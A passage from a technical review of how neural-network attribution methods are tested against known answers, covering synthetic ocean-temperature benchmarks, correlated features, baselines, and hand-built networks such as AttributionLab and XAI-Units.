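An evaluator could read the terms of every linear model in the last three sections from its weights, but this is impossible for a deep network. One way to get a known answer for a deep network is to invent a linear or additive function, use it to generate targets for a large set of inputs, and train the network to predict them. If the network learns the function, a correct attribution method should return the function's terms as its scores. However, a trained network may not use the intended features, an objection that *AttributionLab* (2023) shares with Carmichael and Scheirer.

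Attribution tests that control what a network learns through its training data began with images. In 2019, Yang and Kim's BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods) combined objects from some photographs with backgrounds from others, so that the label could depend on only one of the two. Zhou and colleagues (2022) altered images so that one artificial feature had a known effect on the prediction. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, used small black images containing a letter and two boxes, with labels that followed one of seven rules, such as "1 if both boxes are present". They checked that each network had learned its rule by testing it on images that differed in a single object. Ten attribution methods did reasonably well on average when the rule depended on one object. When it depended on several, no method's average overlap with the right objects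 reached 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

These tests show where a method should put its scores but not how large the scores should be. An additive function also determines their sizes.

### A million artificial ocean maps

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes built the best-known test of this kind in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2022). They generated one million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells. Each cell contains an anomaly, the difference from the normal temperature for the season. They drew the maps from a multivariate normal distribution with the correlations of real monthly observations, so neighboring cells tend to be warm or cold together.

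The target is a sum of 458 functions, one for each cell:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ is a line with five bends and random slopes. One bend is always at zero, and $C_i(0) = 0$, so with a baseline of zero, the true score of cell $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. Neighboring cells have similar slopes, which imitates a climate where nearby waters have similar effects. The bends let warm and cold anomalies have effects of different strength, as El Niño and La Niña do on weather outside the tropics.

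The network had six hidden layers, with 512 units in the first and 16 in the last. The units were ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. After training on 900,000 maps, the network explained just over 99% of the variance of the target on the other 100,000. A linear regression explained 65%. The researchers then correlated each method's map of scores with the map of true terms. They also released the maps, targets and true terms as the *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset* (2022).

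Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and the z rule each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the truth. The gradient and SmoothGrad averaged about zero. In one example, where the true output was 0.066 and the network predicted 0.080, the gradient's correlation was −0.08 and the z rule's was 0.82.

The gradient's score of zero follows from the design. Where a cell's function is a straight line through zero, its term is its slope times its anomaly. Anomalies are positive as often as negative, so a cell with a positive slope has a negative term half the time. Even the exact slopes would therefore have an average correlation of about zero with the terms. Mamalakis and colleagues rightly conclude that the gradient measures sensitivity and should not be read as a contribution. The gradient was at the top of the ranking in OpenXAI because the known answer there is a set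 of coefficients, which are sensitivities.

### How the alpha-beta rule loses the signs

The benchmark also exposed a fault in a popular version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the alpha-beta rule. It treats positive and negative contributions to a unit separately, which avoids the near-zero denominators of the z rule. In its most common setting ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$), it passes relevance back only along positive contributions:

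$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} \, R_j,$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The fraction can never be negative, so relevance keeps the sign it started with, which is the sign of the prediction. On a map with a positive prediction, no cell can get a negative score, and on a map with a negative prediction, no cell can get a positive one.

According to Mamalakis and colleagues, the rule picks out the cells that raise the prediction of a linear model and leaves the others at zero. On the network, however, it highlighted the whole Atlantic as a positive influence in an example where the Atlantic's true contribution was negative.

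A network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. Let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2).$$

When both features are positive, this equals $x_1 - x_2$. At the point $(3, 1)$ the hidden units are 4 and 2, the output is 2, and the terms are 3 and −1. The z rule returns exactly these terms. The alpha-beta rule gives all the relevance to the first hidden unit, because the second contributes negatively to the output. That relevance of 2 is then split 3 to 1 between the features, giving scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The second feature's score has the wrong sign because the rule counts the amount by which the feature raises the output through the first unit, but not the larger amount by which it lowers the output through the second. At $(1, 3)$ the output is −2, and the scores are −0.5 and −1.5 instead of 1 and −3, so the first feature's score has the wrong sign.

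In the benchmark, the rule's scores matched the absolute values of the true terms better than they matched the positive terms alone, which suggests that this mixing was common across the test maps. Deep Taylor decomposition gave similar maps for positive predictions and is not defined for negative ones. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared relevance rules on a network that forecasts a chaotic system. The alpha-beta rule had a correlation of 0.68 with input times gradient, compared with 0.95 for two other rules. They note that it may still suit a user who only wants to find what drives an extreme event.

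### Why the best methods stop at 0.8

A correlation of 0.8 could mean that the methods describe the network imperfectly or that the network has learned the function imperfectly. The linear regression shows how large the second effect can be. With a zero baseline, input times gradient returns the exact terms of a linear model, but on the regression its average correlation with the truth was only about 0.55. All of that shortfall comes from the regression's failure to match the target function.

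Occlusion, integrated gradients and input times gradient all had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the truth. If the network had learned $F$ perfectly, setting cell $i$ to zero would change the output by exactly $C_i(x_i)$, so occlusion would have a correlation of 1. So would integrated gradients, apart from small errors in approximating the integral. These two methods therefore fall short only because the network differs from $F$. Input times gradient would do worse than the other two on a perfect network, because it uses the slope at the cell's current value and ignores any bends between there and zero. The near-tie suggests that the trained network has smoothed out many of those bends.

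Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score is out of reach because the network is only an approximation. They used a million maps to make the approximation very close, and argue that a fair comparison requires this. The network left less than 1% of the variance unexplained, so it was very close by the usual measure. But a correlation of 0.8 implies much larger errors in the terms. If those errors are unrelated to the terms, their variance must be about 56% of the terms' variance, because $1/\sqrt{1.56} \approx 0.8$.

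An additive network can have such small errors in its predictions and such large ones in its terms because errors in different terms can cancel. This happens when the cells are correlated, and real ocean temperatures are far from independent. If the cells were independent, the variances of the errors in the terms would add up to the variance of the error in the prediction. A network that missed 1% of the variance would then have terms with a correlation of about 0.995 with the true ones.

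### How an accurate network can have the wrong terms

Two features are enough to show this. Let each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99, and let the target be $x_1 + x_2$. Suppose the model learns $2x_1$ instead. Its error is $x_2 - x_1$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_2 - x_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1 + x_2)} = 1 - \frac{2 - 2(0.99)}{2 + 2(0.99)} = 1 - \frac{0.02}{3.98} \approx 0.995.$$

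The model explains 99.5% of the variance, but at the point $(1, 1)$ its terms are 2 and 0, while the true terms are 1 and 1. An attribution method that returned 2 and 0 would match the model exactly but have an error of 100% against the true terms.

For any number of features with a variance of 1, let $w$ be the true weights, $\delta$ the errors in the learned weights, and $\Sigma$ the correlation matrix of the features. Then

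$$1 - R^2 = \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma \, \delta}{w^\top \Sigma \, w}, \qquad \text{relative error of the terms} = \frac{\delta^\top \delta}{w^\top w},$$

where the relative error is the summed variance of the errors in the terms divided by the summed variance of the true terms. The two quantities are equal if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, which means uncorrelated features. Otherwise, an error in the weights costs little accuracy if it lies in a direction in which the data hardly vary. In the example that direction is $(1, -1)$, along which the variance is 0.01, compared with 1.99 along $(1, 1)$. A map with 458 correlated cells has many directions of low variance.

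Training also tends to leave errors in those directions. In the reversed example, the target is $2x_1$, and gradient descent fits a linear model starting from weights of zero. The target weights $(2, 0)$ are the sum of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The error along $(1, 1)$ shrinks 199 times as fast as the error along $(1, -1)$, because the speed is proportional to the variance in each direction. If training stops early, the weights will be close to $(1, 1)$, again with an $R^2$ of 0.995. A penalty on large weights also favors $(1, 1)$, since its squares sum to 2 and those of $(2, 0)$ sum to 4.

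The linear regression in the ocean benchmark shows a milder form of the problem. For normally distributed inputs, the best weight for a cell is the average slope of its function, however strongly the cells are correlated, so the regression estimates a sensible straight line for every cell. If the cells were independent, a correlation of 0.55 with the true terms would correspond to an $R^2$ of roughly 0.3. The actual $R^2$ was 0.65, probably because the straight parts of neighboring cells' functions are more strongly correlated than the curved parts, and so make up a larger share of the variance of the sum than of the separate terms.

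An evaluator who invented the target function can check for this by testing the network on inputs without the correlations. If the two features in the first example are independent, $2x_1$ has an $R^2$ of zero as a prediction of $x_1 + x_2$. Kim and colleagues made a comparable check when they varied one object at a time. A deep network may behave erratically on these unfamiliar inputs, so a poor result would not prove that its terms are wrong on ordinary ones. But occlusion also relies on the network's response to unfamiliar inputs, because it sets one cell to zero and leaves the neighboring cells warm.

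### Varying the correlation

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) set out to create conditions that violate the assumption that an accurate network has approximately the right terms. They used the same kind of additive function to produce a series of datasets with increasingly strong correlation between cells. They trained several networks on each dataset, varied the amount of training data, and compared the networks' attributions with the true terms.

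Stronger correlation could greatly increase how much attributions varied between equally accurate networks. Krell and colleagues consider whether the networks had learned different functions or the methods had become worse at describing them. Their results mainly support the first explanation, as expected from the algebra above. They connect it with what statisticians call a Rashōmon set, a group of models that predict about equally well but relate the inputs to the output in different ways.

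They propose using this variation to check attributions on real datasets, where the true terms are unknown. A researcher can train several networks and see whether their attribution maps agree. Disagreement is a good warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence because training can push every network toward the same wrong answer. In the reversed example, every run of gradient descent from weights near zero would end near $(1, 1)$, so comparing the runs would not reveal that the target depends only on $x_1$.

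Krell and colleagues also computed attributions for superpixels (blocks of neighboring cells) rather than single cells. This greatly reduced the variation between networks and brought the attributions closer to the truth. The two-feature example shows why. The functions $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ have very different individual terms, but their totals differ by only $x_1 - x_2$, which has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 2 for the totals themselves. If a network predicts accurately, its total for a strongly correlated group will be approximately right, however it divides that total among the cells.

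Using blocks gives a coarser answer, in which positive and negative terms within a block can cancel. The result also depends on the size of the blocks. In earlier work on a network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and others found that different groupings could produce opposite descriptions of what the model does.

### A climate network without a known answer

The ocean benchmark has a simple baseline because zero is the normal temperature in every cell. Three of the researchers behind it, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), studied the choice of baseline further in *Carefully choose the baseline*. A linear model's terms depend on the baseline, and they examined how much the choice matters for a network trained on more realistic data. They used 80 runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100. The network receives one run's map of yearly temperatures, with 10,512 pixels, and predicts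 the global mean temperature averaged over all the runs. Averaging removes most of the random variation of individual runs, so the network has to recognize the warming that comes from greenhouse gases and other outside causes. It has two hidden layers, with eight and five units, and an average error of 0.068°C.

For a map of the year 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. The researchers explained this one prediction from four baselines:

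| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to divide among the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C |

With a baseline of 0°C, most of the score went to the zone between 55° south and 55° north. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific stood out, while the high latitudes got almost nothing even though they had warmed a great deal. The Himalayas were very important with this baseline but not with 0°C.

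Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for networks, gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline. The researchers attribute this to the simple network and the nearly linear task, so the agreement is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a more complicated task. It does support their advice to use the same baseline for every method in a comparison.

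With the 1850–1880 baseline, the researchers ask which regions made 2022 warmer, which is more than the scores can show. Global warming affects almost every pixel, so a network could estimate it accurately from many different sets of regions, just as $2x_1$ can stand in for $x_1 + x_2$. The maps show which regions this network relied on. The researchers suggest that it gave the high latitudes little weight because temperatures there vary so much from year to year. This is a plausible reason for the network to rely on other regions, but it does not mean that the high latitudes contributed little to the warming.

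### Accurate forecasts with wrong slopes

Accuracy can be misleading even when it is almost perfect. Higgs and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 that are a standard example of chaos. The network forecasts the three variables a short time ahead from their current values, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. The equations multiply variables together, so the true function is not additive and has no unique set of terms. They therefore calculated the exact slopes of the forecast from the equations and inserted them into the formulas for the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients. This gave them a separate known answer for each family of methods.

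Agreement depended heavily on the choice of known answer. For every method except the alpha-beta rule, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the answer for the method's own family, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with an answer for another family. Signs were less informative, because methods got 90% to 100% of them right against their own family's answer and still got 65% to 76% right against another's.

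The states of the Lorenz system trace out two lobes. Forecasting is easy within a lobe, where small disturbances hardly grow, and harder between the lobes, where a small disturbance can send the system to either side. The network's forecasts were better within the lobes, but its attributions there were further from the known answers. Higgs and colleagues explain that where disturbances hardly grow, a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well. Correlated features allow the same kind of mistake, since in both cases it barely increases the training error.

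Part of the pattern may come from the error measure, which was the cosine distance between tables of slopes or scores. Between the lobes, disturbances grow much more in one direction than in others, so a few entries in the table are much larger than the rest. A network that gets those entries right will have a small cosine distance even if the others are wrong. The result is still good evidence that accurate forecasts don't guarantee correct attributions, but it is weaker evidence that the network learned the region between the lobes best.

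### When only the reported weights are wrong

A different failure occurs in networks that produce their own explanations. An interpretable mesomorphic network computes a set of weights for each input, predicts the weighted sum of the features, and reports the weights as the explanation. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, point out that these weights can be meaningless. If the target is $x_1 + 3x_2$, the correct prediction at $(2, 4)$ is 14, which both the weights $(1, 3)$ and the weights $(7, 0)$ give. For any input where $x_1 \neq 0$, the network can predict the target exactly by setting the first weight to $(x_1 + 3x_2)/x_1$ and the second to zero.

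Unlike the model that learned $2x_1$, this network computes exactly the right function, and only the explanation it outputs is wrong. Its gradient is $(1, 3)$, and integrated gradients from zero would return the correct terms, 2 and 12. Hammer and colleagues propose fixing the explanation with a training penalty that requires the weights for one input to also predict the network's output at nearby inputs.

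The tests used data from XAI-Bench, a 2021 benchmark by Liu and colleagues. XAI-Bench draws features from a multivariate normal distribution and computes the target with a linear function, a curved additive function or a function with steps. The main measure is the squared difference between the weights in an explanation and the model's slopes, which are estimated from small changes to the input. The table shows the results for one type of network. Lower values are better.

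| Explanation | Linear | Curved additive | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.98 | 6.00 | 8.81 |
| LIME | 0.00 | 0.43 | 3.20 |
| SHAP | 0.09 | 1.61 | 4.38 |
| Network's own weights, no penalty | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.95 |
| Network's own weights, with penalty | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The penalty clearly makes the weights better descriptions of the model's slopes. Their advantage over SHAP is less surprising, because SHAP measures contributions over the whole distance from a baseline, and these need not match local slopes when the function curves. The measure also compares each explanation with the trained model instead of the known function. This keeps the network's errors out of the score but loses the advantage of using data with a known answer.

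The researchers also report each explanation's correlation with reference Shapley values. On the linear data, LIME, SHAP and both versions of the network scored 0.88 or 0.89. Errors of the same size are unlikely from such different methods, so the scores probably fall short of 1 because of something the methods share, such as the trained models or the definition of the reference values. On the curved additive data, no explanation scored above 0.13, and SHAP itself scored 0.09.

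### Terms behind class labels

Classification adds another difficulty, because labels do not determine the terms even with unlimited data. In its linear task, *AGOP-IxG* generates three class scores from five of 20 features, with random weights, and labels each case with the class that has the highest score. The other 15 features are noise. The known answer for a case is the absolute size of each term in the score of its class, measured from the feature means and scaled to sum to 1. A network with 92.1% accuracy on new cases produced these results:

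| Method | Rank correlation with known answer | Share of score given to noise features |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 25% |
| Input times gradient | 0.52 | 30% |

The 15 noise features all tie at zero in the known answer, but a trained network will almost always give them slightly different scores. With the usual treatment of ties, this limits the rank correlation to 0.76, even for a method that ranks the five real features perfectly and puts all the noise features below them. The two best methods are close to that limit, so their results are better than they look for a linear task.

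The known answer is also questionable. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1.5 in all three class scores. It changes the scores equally, so it never affects which is highest and has no effect on the labels, yet the known answer still gives it a share of the score. More generally, adding the same amount to a feature's weight in every class leaves the labels unchanged. A linear classifier trained in the standard way from weights of zero ends up with weights that sum to zero across the classes, so true weights of 1, 2 and −1 would at best become about 0.33, 1.33 and −1.67, up to a common scale. A fairer test would compare the terms of the difference between two class scores, since adding the same amount to a feature's weight in both classes does not change those terms.

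The scores for noise features may not be mistakes either. The network was 98.8% confident on average, well above its accuracy, which is a common sign of overfitting. An overfitted network may use the noise features, and scores that reflect this use are correct. *AGOP-IxG* excludes misclassified cases from its evaluation for this reason, but the network computes the same function for correctly classified cases, so it may use noise features there too.

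The best-performing method filters the gradient through a matrix of average gradients from the training data, which removes directions that seldom matter. The filter may remove noise that the attribution method introduced, or it may remove the network's own errors. If it removes the network's errors, the scores move closer to the invented function and further from the network they are supposed to explain.

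### Recovering curved components

The same ambiguity affects a more recent test with nonlinear components, in *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026). The researchers generated 1,000 samples with five features, trained networks on 800 and used the other 200 for scoring. The target is the sum of the absolute value of the first feature, the cube of the second, the exponential of the third and the sine of twice the fourth, plus a little noise. The fifth feature has no effect.

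The method estimates a whole curve for each feature. It passes inputs through the network with only one feature active at a time and records the values in the last hidden layer. Because the output is a weighted sum of those values, the method can look for the part of the output explained by the values recorded for one feature but not by those recorded for the others. It treats the remainder as an interaction.

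To score a method, they subtract the average from each true component and from the method's scores for that feature, then calculate how much of the component's variance the scores explain. Subtracting the averages means that the choice of a fixed baseline doesn't matter for an additive function, as in the covariance test described earlier. They also measure how closely the scores for all the features add up to the network's output.

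| Method | Recovery of the true components | Recovery of the network's output | Average absolute score of the unused feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| NObSP | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.009 |
| SHAP (regression version) | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.022 |

SHAP and integrated gradients account for the output perfectly but recover the components less well. This shows, on a trained network, that completeness does not make individual scores correct.

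It is less clear that NObSP describes the network better. The target has no interactions, so any interaction in the network is an error it learned in training. NObSP leaves these interactions out, which is why its scores recover only 97.5% of the variance of the output. SHAP and integrated gradients have to divide them among the features, which moves their scores away from the true components. On an exactly additive network, both methods would recover the network's own components up to small numerical errors. NObSP's lead may therefore come largely from discarding the network's errors. This helps a scientist who wants to find the function behind the data, but an auditor who needs to know what the network does needs an explanation that includes those errors.

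## Networks built so that the answer is known

An evaluator can set every weight in a network by hand, so that the known answer follows from the network's arithmetic. A trained network might learn a function other than the intended one.

*AttributionLab* gives an extreme example of how training can go wrong. The dataset had two images, one per class. One image contained a rectangle in the center and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other contained a round object in the center and another near the lower right edge. The trained network classified both images correctly, even when they contained only the edge objects. When they contained only the central objects, it put both in the same class.

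The test in *AttributionLab* cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the network completely ignored the central objects. Suppose a positive score means the first class, and the score is 2, plus 3 or −3 from the edge object and 1 or −1 from the central one. The full images score 6 and −2, and the edge objects alone score 5 and −1, which gives the right class for both images. The central objects alone score 3 and 1, which puts both images in the first class, even though the central object contributes 1 or −1 to the score of every full image. Still, an evaluator who assumed that both objects mattered equally would be checking attributions against the wrong answer.

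### A network that counts colored pixels

The main hand-built network in *AttributionLab* finds the most common of four colors in an image. Each image has four patches, each with its own color, on a dark gray background whose red, green and blue values are all 20. About half the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background color.

The first layers detect colors, using only weighted sums and ReLUs. For whole numbers $x$, the function

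$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Two such functions can pick out a single number:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

With $N = 5$, an input of 4 gives $0 - 0 = 0$, an input of 5 gives $1 - 0 = 1$, and an input of 6 gives $1 - 1 = 0$. To detect the color $(R, G, B)$, the network combines three of these:

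$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big),$$

which equals 1 only if all three values match.

The next layers count the detections. In the simplest version, all their weights are 1. Another version looks more like a trained network because its weights are irregular, but the researchers chose them so that each pixel's contributions along all routes through the counter add up to exactly 1. Before the final softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities, the score for color $k$ is therefore

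$$f_k(x) = \sum_p C_k(x_p),$$

where $x_p$ contains the three values of pixel $p$. This is an additive function with pixels as its features. Measured from the true background, every pixel of color $k$ has a term of 1, whatever the rest of the image looks like.

The function is not linear, however, and the three values within a pixel interact because the detector needs all of them to match. The function is also very steep. On the straight path from the background to the orange $(255, 127, 0)$, the three values move by 235, 107 and 20, or 362 in total. The formulas above imply that the detector stays at zero until the last 1/362 of the path. Exact integrated gradients would give the pixel a total of 1, but software that samples the slope at 50 evenly spaced points could miss the rise.

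*AttributionLab* argues that its networks are large enough to stand in for ordinary ones. Its example is a related network that counts white pixels and returns the remainder after dividing the count by a fixed number, 30 by default. This network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, while ResNet-8, a small standard image network, has 10 layers and 1,227,594 parameters.

Trained networks also respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs. To imitate this, the researchers added channels that switch on for any color other than the four targets and the background, and connected them to the counter at random. Black is one of these unfamiliar colors, although a person can hardly tell it from the dark gray background.

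### Scoring the methods on the pixel counter

The known answer is a mask with 1 for pixels of the winning color, −1 for pixels of the other three colors and 0 for the background. *AttributionLab* compares each method's scores $a_j$ with the mask values $g_j$ through soft versions of precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

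It first scales the scores to between −1 and 1. If four pixels have mask values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a method returns 1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, the precision is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 and the recall is 1.2/2 = 0.6. A method passes if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is at least 0.5.

The positive part of the mask matches the terms of $f_k$, but the negative part doesn't match any output of the network. Pixels of other colors have no effect on $f_k$, and they affect the softmax probability very unequally. If the counts are 520, 500, 400 and 300, an extra pixel of the second color multiplies the odds against the winner by about 2.7, while an extra pixel of the third color changes them by less than one part in $10^{43}$.

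| Method | Setting | Passes at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Black baseline | No |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | True background as baseline | Yes |
| Deep SHAP | Signs disregarded | Yes |
| Deep SHAP | Positive or negative pixels alone | No |
| LIME | Felzenszwalb segmentation | No |
| LIME | Quickshift segmentation | Yes, but not at 0.6 |
| LIME | Segment Anything | Yes, also at 0.6 |
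| Grad-CAM, IBA, ExPerturb | Positive pixels alone, smoothed mask | Yes |

(The last three methods produce smooth maps of positive evidence only.)

LIME's results depend on the algorithm that divides the image into regions, since all pixels in a region share one score. Even regions that outlined every patch perfectly would include the background pixels scattered inside the patches, giving a precision of about 0.5, a recall of 1, and an F1 score of about 0.67. LIME with Segment Anything therefore came close to its best possible result.

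*AttributionLab* concludes from Deep SHAP's mixed signs that the method finds the relevant pixels but does not reliably show the direction of their influence. But the test used a black baseline, on which the network behaves erratically, and measured the output after the softmax. Either choice could have caused the wrong signs. On the white-pixel network, where black is the true background, Deep SHAP found almost exactly the right pixels, but that known answer has no negative values, so the result cannot show whether the method distinguishes positive from negative influence.

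Because the answer was known, the researchers could also check the tests that people use when it isn't. They ranked eight methods by F1 score and by three such tests: adding pixels in order of their attribution scores, deleting them in that order, and Ancona and colleagues' comparison of summed scores with changes in the output.

| Response to unfamiliar colors | Insertion | Deletion | Summed scores |
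|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The numbers are rank correlations with the F1 ranking. They support the suspicion that deletion tests partly measure a network's reaction to strange inputs. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison includes only eight methods, and because the F1 scores cover only positive pixels in the first row but all foreground pixels in the second.

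### Small networks with one behavior each

Programmers check software with unit tests, each of which exercises one small function. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, apply the idea to attribution methods with a collection of small hand-built networks. One is exactly linear. It has a layer of ReLUs, which is no obstacle because $wx = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-wx)$. Another is linear up to its final softmax. The others are nonlinear:

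- **Conflict:** one feature cancels the effect of another.
- **Interaction:** a yes/no feature decides which of two weights applies to another feature.
- **Meaningful zero:** the output changes when a feature has the value zero, as a heart rate of zero should change a diagnosis.
- **Other units:** one has an abrupt change of slope, and several compute logical formulas.

The table gives mean squared errors against the known answer, with a baseline of zero. The last column is for networks trained on the conflict data.

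| Method | Linear | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Conflict, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.061 |
| SHAP (regression version) | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.574 |
| Shapley values (sampling) | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.068 |
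| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.253 |

Every method in the table recovers the linear terms. LIME's coefficients need no conversion here, evidently because this version switches each feature between its actual value and zero, which makes the coefficients equal to the terms. A version of LIME with a penalty on its coefficients had an error of 0.005, as expected, because the penalty shrinks them.

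On the nonlinear units, part of the error arises because Lee and colleagues define the known answer by switching the features on in a fixed order. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the output and a second cancels it. In that order, the first feature contributes 3 and the second −3. In the opposite order, both contribute 0. The Shapley values average the two orders, giving 1.5 and −1.5, so even an exact calculation of them would count as wrong. The gradient-based methods return 0 for both features, because the second feature switches off the hidden unit that carries the signal.

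Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of LIME and the regression version of SHAP to their reliance on linear approximations of nonlinear networks. That cannot be the whole explanation for SHAP, because its regression gives exact Shapley values even for nonlinear functions with enough samples. The sampling version of SHAP estimates the same values from the same baseline, but its error on the conflict unit is 0.055, compared with 0.470 for the regression version, so most of the gap must be approximation error.

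### Networks that apply logical rules

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a convolutional network that recognizes small patterns in a 3 by 3 grid and assigns a class according to which patterns appear where. Its units clip their outputs to between 0 and 1, so a unit with two weights of 1 computes AND if its intercept is −1 and OR if its intercept is 0. A unit with a weight of −1 and an intercept of 1 computes NOT.

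Such a network is not additive, so defining its known answer again requires a convention. The researchers trace influence back from the class score. AND passes its full influence to both inputs, while OR divides it among the active ones. If a class requires two patterns and both are present, each pattern gets 1, as it does with occlusion, whereas integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each 1/2. Brandt and colleagues divide every map by its largest absolute value, which hides this disagreement.

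The test covered 14 methods and combined precision, recall and signs into a measure from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients scored 0.94 and input times gradient 0.90. No other method scored above 0.67, and LIME was last with 0.41. SmoothGrad did fairly well on pixels that raised the class score but gave negative scores to many pixels that did not lower that score.

Brandt and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a pattern, including copies in positions that the later layers do not use. Highlighting those copies is plainly an error, because they have no effect on the output. They also found that no method fully explained why an image belonged to a class defined by the absence of a pattern, but this is not necessarily a fault in the methods. If the place where the pattern would be is black and the baseline is also black, those pixels do not differ from the baseline, and any method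 that measures contributions from it must give them zero. Brandt and colleagues note that darkening pixels suits classes that require a pattern but not classes that exclude one.

Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) add a hand-built vision transformer in *BEAM*, a successor they presented in August 2026. This type of network cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. The researchers report both faults again, along with unequal accuracy on positive and negative pixels and wrong explanations of nonlinear relationships.

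### An image model that is exactly linear

The simplest model of this kind is not a network at all. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, took 574 photographs in which people had marked the pixels of the main object. Let $G$ be the set of object pixels and $S$ the pixels that remain visible after the rest are hidden. Their model returns the share of the object that is still visible:

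$$v(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

Each object pixel has a term of $1/|G|$, and every other pixel has a term of zero. Unlike a real classifier, this model is certain to use the whole object and nothing else, so the object's outline is the correct known answer.

On a linear function, Shapley values should have no error. The methods in this experiment have errors because they score regions of pixels to save time. They start with the whole image, repeatedly split the most important regions until they use up a fixed number of model evaluations, and spread each region's score evenly over its pixels. Suppose the object has 1,000 pixels and an unsplit region of 100 pixels contains 25 of them. The region's total score of 0.025 is exact, but each of its pixels gets 0.00025, when the true terms are 0.001 for the 25 object pixels and zero for the other 75.

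The experiment therefore measures how well the regions fit the object. The existing SHAP method for images cuts rectangles in half. The new method first merges neighboring pixels of similar color into regions, and it did better on all four measures at 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. In a further comparison with up to 2,000 evaluations, the existing method needed many more evaluations to match it.

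Rashid and colleagues call the experiment fully unbiased because the model is linear. Linearity does make the known answer unbiased, but the photographs may favor their method, which draws its boundaries where the color changes, as it tends to at the edges of objects. The method's advantage might well disappear if $G$ were an arbitrary rectangle with no visible edge. Hiding one pixel at a time would recover every term exactly, but it would take about 50,000 evaluations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

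### Measuring the answer by removing parts

An evaluator can also take a trained network and find the answer by experiment. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, 2023) does this with computer-generated birds made of parts such as wings and beaks. The evaluator removes a part and records how far the output falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered picture resembles those used in training. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth) takes a similar approach with image patches. It trains networks on pictures with one patch deleted, then compares each patch's attribution score with the fall in the output when that patch is deleted.

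Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the method to silhouettes of the birds, to time series made from their outlines, and to tables. For the product $x_1 x_2$, a known answer of this kind disagreed with integrated gradients and Shapley values. For an additive function $f(x) = c + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$ no such disagreement arises. If removing a part $S$ sets its features to baseline values $r_j$, all the other terms cancel:

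$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) = \sum_{j \in S} \big[ g_j(x_j) - g_j(r_j) \big].$$

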